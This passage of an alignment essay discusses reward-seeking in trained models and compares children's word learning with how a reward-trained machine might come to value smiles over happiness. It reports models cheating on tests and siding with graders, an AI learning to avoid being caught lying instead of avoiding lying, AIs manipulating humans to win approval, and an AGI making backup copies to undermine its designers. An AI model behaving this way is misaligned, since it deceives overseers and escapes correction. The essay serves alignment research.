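On programming style, too, the model sided with the grader more often on average as the run went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

The later version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it less honest. The striking fall to 9 per cent suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. The size of the trend varied between tasks, and invented documents may shift a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to reward.

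In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. So reinforcement learning does not always make a model reward-seeking, and it is not yet clear which features of o3's training made it reward-seeking.

### What variety removes and what it favours

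Adding unusual levels stopped the agent from running past the coin, but variety may not stop reward-seeking, because it affects the candidates differently. Suppose that each new kind of situation has a 10 per cent chance of separating an accidental proxy, such as "the end of the level", from the reward, and that in 2 per cent of situations the reward function is wrong and rewards something other than what the designers intended. The table gives the chance that each candidate still fits every reward.

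| Kinds of situation in training | Accidental proxy | What the designers meant | The reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 100% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 2% | 100% |

Accidental proxies disappear quickly. The intended goal disappears more slowly, because it conflicts with the reward only where the reward function is wrong. No amount of variety rules out the reward itself, because it cannot conflict with itself. A perfect reward function would keep the middle column at 100 per cent, but the last two columns would then be identical, so training could not favour the intended goal over the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual remedy for proxies has the same limit, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants scores as well as one that does what its developers intend.

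Varied training may also make reward-seeking easier to learn than the alternatives. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

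A rough example shows how variety could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a learner divides 1,000 attempts equally among its training environments. It can learn a separate trick for each environment, or learn to work out what the grader wants and apply that everywhere. Let the success rate after n attempts be n/(n + 100) for a trick and n/(n + 500) for the general strategy, which is harder to learn.

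| Environments | Attempts at each trick | Success with separate tricks | Success with the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 200 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 20 | 17% | 67% |

Training favors the tricks when there are few environments and the general strategy when there are many, because every attempt improves the general strategy. In the more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. For this to happen, reasoning about reward has to give an advantage on average, and skill at it has to carry over between environments at least as well as other skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a model that reasons about reward.

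Readers of the post raised further doubts. One suggested that narrower motives might lead a model to effective strategies more readily than thinking about reward does. Another pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments, so usefulness across environments cannot define reward-seeking. A strategy of working out what the designers meant and doing it would be as general as reward-seeking, so variety alone should not put it at a disadvantage. It does worse only where the reward function rewards something other than what they meant, which makes the accuracy of the reward more important as training becomes more varied.

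## Which constraints a reward system would have to copy

The five constraints that help children learn words are the whole-object bias, the taxonomic bias, mutual exclusivity, joint attention and intent-reading. Each has a rough counterpart for a machine that learns what to value from rewards, but designers would have to build the counterparts in different places.

| Constraint on words | Counterpart for rewards | Where it belongs |
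|---|---|---|
| Whole-object bias | Credit the reward to a whole thing and not to one of its features | Learning algorithm |
| Taxonomic bias | Extend the value to things of the same kind | Learning algorithm, with varied data |
| Mutual exclusivity | Avoid crediting a reward to a concept that already explains another signal | Learning algorithm, and a reward system with several signals |
| Joint attention | When a reward arrives, attend to what the designers had in mind | Attention |
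| Intent-reading | Treat the reward as evidence of what the designers meant | Data first, then the link between reward and values |

Some of them would do nothing for the machine rewarded for smiles, and one could make it worse.

### Whole objects and kinds

A brain-like AGI might pick out objects and kinds without any special rule. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that children must have most of their concepts before they hear names for them, because one example can be enough to learn a word. For instance, an adult points at a cow and says "cow", and the toddler then points at a different cow and says "cow?".

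A child who considered every possible meaning could not learn a word from a few examples. Suppose that what the child sees at one moment amounts to a million bits. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, far more than there are atoms in the known universe, and a meaning is a rule that determines whether the word applies to each one. A child who gave every such rule an equal chance would have to be told separately whether the word applied to each picture. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the child must seriously consider only a few meanings. In their account, the child has already sorted what it sees into clusters and needs about one example to attach a word to each.

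A commenter objected that the number of possible meanings could still be huge, as long as the child and the adult find the same few likely. Someone who says "the moon" can rely on a listener from Earth to think of the right one, although the galaxy is full of moons. Wentworth and Lorell's side largely accepted this.

Two learners also need similar clusters, or the word will mean different things to them. As a small test, Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 irises, without telling it the species. The labels from one run contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing the labels from the other run left only about 0.22 bits uncertain. Each run's labels therefore removed about 86 per cent of the uncertainty about the other's.

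Whole objects could emerge in a similar way. A moving teacup consists of many particles, and a learner could record the path of every one. But it would need to store much less information if it recorded the cup's shape once, since that stays the same over time, and its movement once, since all the particles share it. A learner that did this would single out the teacup, much as Spelke's infants group surfaces that move together. Wentworth and Lorell describe both models as toys with large gaps.

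The result is less helpful for values. A visitor is an object, but happiness is a state of the visitor, and much of what people care about is states and relations, such as being healthy or being honest with a friend. If the smile-rewarded machine had a whole-object bias, it would attribute the reward from its first cheerful visits to the visitor as a whole, and "person present" would get all the weight. The first bored visitor would show that this was wrong. The machine would then have to look among the visitor's features, and a smile is the easiest one to find. Children have a similar difficulty with verbs, but they can use the surrounding sentence to learn them, and a machine learning from reward has no sentence to use.

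The taxonomic bias does slightly better. A photograph of a smile looks like a smile but is a different kind of thing, so a learner that extended its values by kind would at first give the photograph little value. But the detector would still reward it for the photograph. The bias also doesn't specify how broad the kind is. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes observes that some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't, and that someone may start caring about bees after reading a blog post.

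A world-model may also not supply the right concepts unaided. Another objection to Wentworth and Lorell was that a learner built only to predict its own perceptions might organise all its concepts around itself. People may think in terms of a shared world partly because they have to talk to one another. If so, a machine that learned alone could have a detailed concept of how visitors look to it but no separate concept of how they feel.

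A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* argued that someone who cannot tell a genuine smile from a pained one can, in practice, care only about the curve of the lips. Byrnes replied that people can care about creatures they will never see. The commenter agreed, but said people still need some way of representing what they care about. Designers would therefore have to check that the machine has a concept of happiness before expecting any reward to attach to it.

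### Synonyms until something new happens

A learner with the right concepts still has to choose between those that have always occurred together. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed this in 2018 using Quine's rabbit. He imagined a symbol, G, that becomes active in a speaker's brain whenever the speaker says "gavagai". Enough observations will show whether G predicts rabbits better than it predicts storms. If it does, the word means "rabbit" and not "there will be a storm tonight".

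"Undetached rabbit part" is harder to exclude, because no situation the speaker ordinarily meets would distinguish it from "rabbit". Armstrong treats the two as synonyms as long as that is true. A very strange situation might distinguish them, but then nobody could tell whether G had meant one of them all along or the speaker had just extended the word to a new case.

If a machine has met only visitors who were both smiling and happy, its experience does not distinguish the two words. More varied data would separate them in the situations its designers thought of, but a capable machine could create new ones, for example by inventing a drug that makes people smile whether or not they are happy. Its training would not have determined whether it valued smiling or happiness, and its designers would find out from what it did.

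Armstrong also suggests looking at which other symbols are active. If the speaker has one symbol for "part of an animal" and it stays inactive when G is active, the word probably doesn't mean a rabbit part. Engineers can check this in a machine much more easily than linguists can in a brain.

### One concept for each reward

Mutual exclusivity resembles blocking in animals but works in the opposite direction. A child who has a word for an object does not learn a second word for it, while an animal that has learned one predictor of a shock does not learn a second predictor. If rewards correspond to words and concepts to objects, mutual exclusivity limits each concept to one reward, and blocking limits each reward to one concept.

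A strict rule of one concept for each reward would commit the machine to whichever concept first predicted its reward. That would be good if the machine learned happiness first, but smiles are easier to detect and match the detector exactly. Byrnes expects the same problem with honesty. He thinks an AI would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught leads directly to visible annoyance.

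People can also resist changing an early commitment because they judge the change by their present values. Byrnes argues in his plan that someone who loved the moon would not choose to believe it was a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because a plan to deceive themselves would score badly by those values. The same commenter pointed out that this argument applies equally to someone who already thinks the paper circle is the moon. If a friend explains the mistake, accepting the correction looks bad by that person's present values, because they would have to guard a distant rock instead of a piece of paper, which is easier to guard.

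Even a correct commitment may not last, because a learner's concepts change as it learns. A gosling can stop learning what its mother looks like because she will look much the same next month. A commenter on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13* pointed out that a parent's predictor for "my kid" has to keep learning, because a human child changes a great deal. The commenter worried more about changes inside the learner, because a rapidly improving AGI might change its concepts much faster than an adult does.

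In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a reader predicted that someone who saw no human face for months, even in pictures, could lose their compassion, because nothing would maintain the link. Byrnes doubted that his theory implied this, since the drift could take far longer. But it could happen much sooner in a machine that learns in a day what takes a person years.

A rule of one reward for each concept looks more promising, but it requires a second signal, such as one that marks smiling faces and brings no reward. Because smiles would then have their own signal, the machine would look for something else to explain the reward, just as a child who knows an object's name looks for another meaning when someone calls it "pewter".

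If the designers of the smile-rewarded machine excluded smiles, a in its formula would be 0, and the cheerful visits would require b + c + d = 1, where b, c and d are the weights of happiness, a person's presence and the reward signal. But a photograph of a smiling face also brings a reward of 1, and only the reward signal is left to explain it, so d = 1 and happiness gets no weight. Excluding smiles would therefore push the machine towards valuing the reward signal itself, which is a worse mistake than valuing smiles.

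Mutual exclusivity would help somewhat if photographs brought no reward. The learner's experience with cheerful and bored visitors would then leave only happiness and the reward signal as explanations, and the two would share the weight. Mutual exclusivity can help a learner choose between explanations of a correct signal, but it cannot make up for a faulty signal.

### Attention that takes in enough

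The closest thing to joint attention in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is the reflex that turns a person's attention to a spider. In joint attention another person chooses the target, whereas the reflex targets whatever set off the detector. That works for spiders, because what sets off the detector is also what there is to fear, but the smile detector would direct the machine's attention to a mouth.

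Looking closely at mouths could remove happiness from the machine's values, even without a photograph. Suppose that every visitor in training is both happy and smiling, and that the machine notices every smile but notices the happiness on only three visits in ten. If we ignore the other two candidates, the smile has to predict the whole reward on the seven visits when the machine misses the happiness, so its weight rises to 1. Happiness then adds nothing to the prediction on the other three visits, and its weight falls to 0. If the machine had noticed both every time, happiness would have kept some of the weight.

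The machine would need to attend to more than the mouth. Designers could try copying the simulated infant of Triesch and colleagues, which learned to follow gaze through simple rewards. A human trainer could then direct the machine's attention by looking from a visitor's smile to the present the visitor had just opened. Gaze following belongs in the attention system, supported by crude rewards and a cooperative trainer. But gaze indicates locations, so it can't pick out happiness itself.

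### Reading the designers' intentions

Designers can write a reward rule that responds to signs of communication, such as eye contact or a certain tone of voice, but not one that works out from those signs what the person means, because that step depends on concepts the learner has not yet formed. Byrnes's theory has this problem. In one of his examples, a woman called Zoe speaks to get someone's attention, and a reader asked how the Steering Subsystem could detect this, since it can't interpret words. The sound of a voice breaking a silence might be enough, but the reader noted that this would not cover every case.

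Intent-reading therefore has to be learned from data before the reward can use it, which creates a timing problem. In his 2023 plan, Byrnes hopes that an AGI will understand the concept its designers want it to value long before it is willing and able to undermine them, for example by making backup copies of itself. The designers could then attach value to the concept during that period. He suggests that isolating the system, or letting it learn only by watching at first, would help.

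A machine that could read intentions would also need to treat its reward differently. Textbooks usually describe reward as what the learner is trying to get. One commenter has proposed treating it instead as evidence about something else that is valuable, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. A learner unsure what its reward indicated would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later find it had been wrong.

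The difference shows up with photographs. Suppose the machine starts out thinking it four times as likely that its designers meant happiness as that they meant smiles. A photograph of a smiling face then brings a reward. If they meant smiles, this was certain to happen. If they meant happiness, it would happen only if their detector was too crude to tell a photograph from a person, and the machine gives that an even chance. The odds in favour of happiness fall from 4 to 1 to

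4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1.

A second photograph would not correct the error, because a detector that misclassified the first as a person will also misclassify the next. A machine that only adjusts its weights to fit its rewards would move further from happiness each time. So this is the only one of the five constraints that could correct for a faulty detector, but it requires a lot of knowledge about people and the devices they build.

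The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner described a further difficulty in 2018. He imagined an AI that learns a model of the world, looks for what a few human-chosen examples of good situations have in common, and tries to bring about more of it. The AI might pick out accidental features, as an image classifier may learn that grass is part of being a dog. A cleverer AI would find a better explanation of what the examples share, which is that humans picked them all. This is true but isn't what the humans were trying to communicate. An AI that aimed to produce situations humans would pick could design them to persuade people, or even show a pattern of flashing lights that made people press the button for picking a situation. Steiner compares this to looking at the pointing finger instead of the object.

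Xu and Tenenbaum found that people use the same fact when they learn words. Learners are trying to work out what the speaker has in mind, and the choice of examples is a clue. A learner trying to be picked can use the same knowledge to cheat. Steiner proposes that the AI reason about human intentions and categories, and that its designers understand that reasoning well enough to connect it to the AI's motivation before they switch it on. He looked in the philosophy of reference for a way to do this, but found little about how a listener interprets what someone else refers to.

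### Pointing at a value by its word

Designers could avoid the detector by using a word that the machine already understands. Byrnes introduces his version with a thought experiment in which the person you admire most tells you that the moon is the best thing there is, and this makes a huge impression on you. You might start collecting pictures of the moon and be horrified by a villain's plan to blow it up. In his model, the value of a thought is roughly the sum of the values of its parts, so a high value for "the moon" raises the value of every plan that involves it.

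To do the same with an AGI, designers would show it videos, find the neurons that become active when someone says "human flourishing", and give that concept a very high value. Byrnes preferred "human flourishing" to "I am being helpful" because designers could identify the second concept only by catching the machine being sincerely helpful, and a machine that was pretending would behave the same way. He also thought the target had to be a single concept, not a long definition. In 2026 he still did not know how to give a brain-like AGI a complicated goal described in ordinary language. He thinks the possible targets are simple or concrete concepts, things designers can check at once, and people's feelings.

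For the machine rewarded for smiles, this would mean setting the weight of "happy person" to 1 by hand. The photographs would then do no damage, as long as the designers also stopped the reward from changing the weights again. A reader of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* suggested that a system could learn abstract concepts fairly easily from text alone, so such concepts may not be hard to find.

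The word is then ambiguous instead of the reward, since the neurons might represent only someone saying it. Byrnes proposes studying when they are active and what they connect to, which is much the same as Armstrong's test. If they respond to a silent film of a thriving village, for example, they represent more than the sound of the phrase. He adds that the machine has to understand that the world is real and videos are not, which might require training it in a robot body.

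He has since described a deeper problem. "Flourishing" is partly another word for "good". When people ask themselves whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it, so their innate reactions help decide the answer. A machine with the concept but without those reactions would have only a bundle of associations, so the concept seems to extend to new cases much more reliably in people than it would in the machine.

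One commenter thought that this underestimates existing AI, and guessed that Claude 4 Opus's judgments of possible futures would be closer to Byrnes's than most people's would be after a day's reflection. Byrnes accepts that language models give sensible answers about science-fiction scenarios, but says these scenarios aren't really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Armstrong's difficulty therefore remains, because success in all the situations that people have written about is good evidence about similar situations but much weaker evidence about a world that a powerful AI has changed beyond recognition.

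Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that human values are mostly linguistic concepts. In his view, people learn them from their culture, the same way they learn other concepts, and the reward system attaches feelings to them afterwards. If so, a machine trained on human text would naturally learn these concepts too.

Millidge expects the problem of reference in rewards to become easier as models grow, because values become more prominent among their concepts. Trainers can also tell a model why they rewarded it, which a smile detector cannot do. As evidence, he reported that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. OpenAI's trainers had probably never rated such songs, so the model seemed to have extended a general political preference to a new case. The example shows that rewards can attach to broad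 concepts, but not that they attach to the ones the trainers intended. Millidge also noted that users could talk these models out of their apparent values.

A drawback of the same mechanism is that if a learner represents two concepts as similar because they often occur together, a high value for one will spread to the other. Millidge thinks that propaganda works like this, by repeatedly pairing a cause with things that people already like. Smiles and happiness occur together very often in human writing, so a machine that learned to value happiness from text would probably also value smiles to some extent.

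Byrnes and Millidge disagree most about why people care about the things their words refer to. Byrnes thinks that people absorb their culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they copy the people they admire. He points out that moral movements differ enormously, but none campaigns about whether trees have an even number of leaves, because each draws on something people already find moving, such as compassion or a sense of justice. Designers mainly need to copy the data if Millidge is right, but if Byrnes is right, a machine given only the data could use the words perfectly without caring about what they refer to.

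### Where words and rewards differ

The most serious objection to the comparison is that knowing what someone means is different from wanting it. A child can learn the word "broccoli" without liking broccoli. The constraints on word learning all produce knowledge, so an AI could copy them all, understand exactly what its designers meant, and still pursue something else.

A learner cannot value a concept that it does not have or cannot tell apart from similar ones, so these constraints solve a necessary part of the problem. The learner also needs a reason to care, which people seem to have. Byrnes proposes an innate "Approval Reward", a good feeling that comes from thinking that someone you like is pleased with you. It would give a learner a reason to find out what other people want and to take pride in doing it.

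Byrnes is unsure whether this would work in a powerful AI, and argues both sides in a dialogue with himself. The pessimist says that an AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into admiring it, the same problem as with Steiner's pointing finger. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. This kind of pride does not depend on changing anyone's mind. But the optimist's case so far rests on human examples, and few people have had the power to change what everyone else thinks.

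Words and rewards also differ in their source, since a word comes from a speaker with a referent in mind and a reward comes from a detector that has no mind. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. These are the same rule, though the first sounds wise and the second dangerous, because the penalty can arrive only when something detects the lie. Suppose a lie gains the machine 0.2, the penalty is 1, and the designers catch one lie in ten. Lying then earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average, and the machine will earn more if it learns to lie without getting caught.

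A reward rule also contains no sign that its designers made a mistake. If they accidentally swapped the rewards for winning and losing at the board game Reversi, a program like AlphaZero would become extremely good at losing. A person told to lose would probably find the instruction odd and ask about it.

The designers did mean something, even though their detector doesn't. A learner that knows who wrote the rule can treat it like a note they left, as in the calculation about photographs. This answers the objection only for a machine whose goal is to do what the designers meant. People have also spent a very long time shaping language to communicate ideas, whereas the designers of a reward rule may get only one attempt.

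In one respect, a learner seems to get more information from rewards than from words. Adults don't always correct a child who calls a cat a dog, but a reward function returns a value every time. A reward of 0 when the bored visitor is present rules out "person present" as the thing being rewarded. But the machine gets rewards only in the situations it visits, while a child hears other people say "dog" whatever the child does.

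This makes some mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose the designers install a better detector that recognises happiness nine times in ten, even in people who don't smile. The machine expects a reward of 0.5 from a reserved visitor and 0.45 from tidying a shelf, so it goes to the visitor. The visitor is happy, but the detector misses it and the machine gets no reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate for reserved visitors falls to 0.4, and from then on it tidies shelves. It never learns that happy reserved visitors would have brought it 0.9 on average. If its estimate had been too high instead, it would have gone back to reserved visitors and corrected the estimate.

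Designers can deal with much of this by choosing the situations themselves, as they did when they moved the coin in CoinRun, provided that the detector gives the right answer in each one. But they cannot set up every situation in advance. Byrnes gives the example of a child who thinks that eating lots of sweets is wonderful until it eats too many and feels sick. Feeling sick changes what the child wants, but only after it has overeaten. Byrnes points out that if an AI wiped out humanity and then felt terrible about it, its regret would be no consolation.
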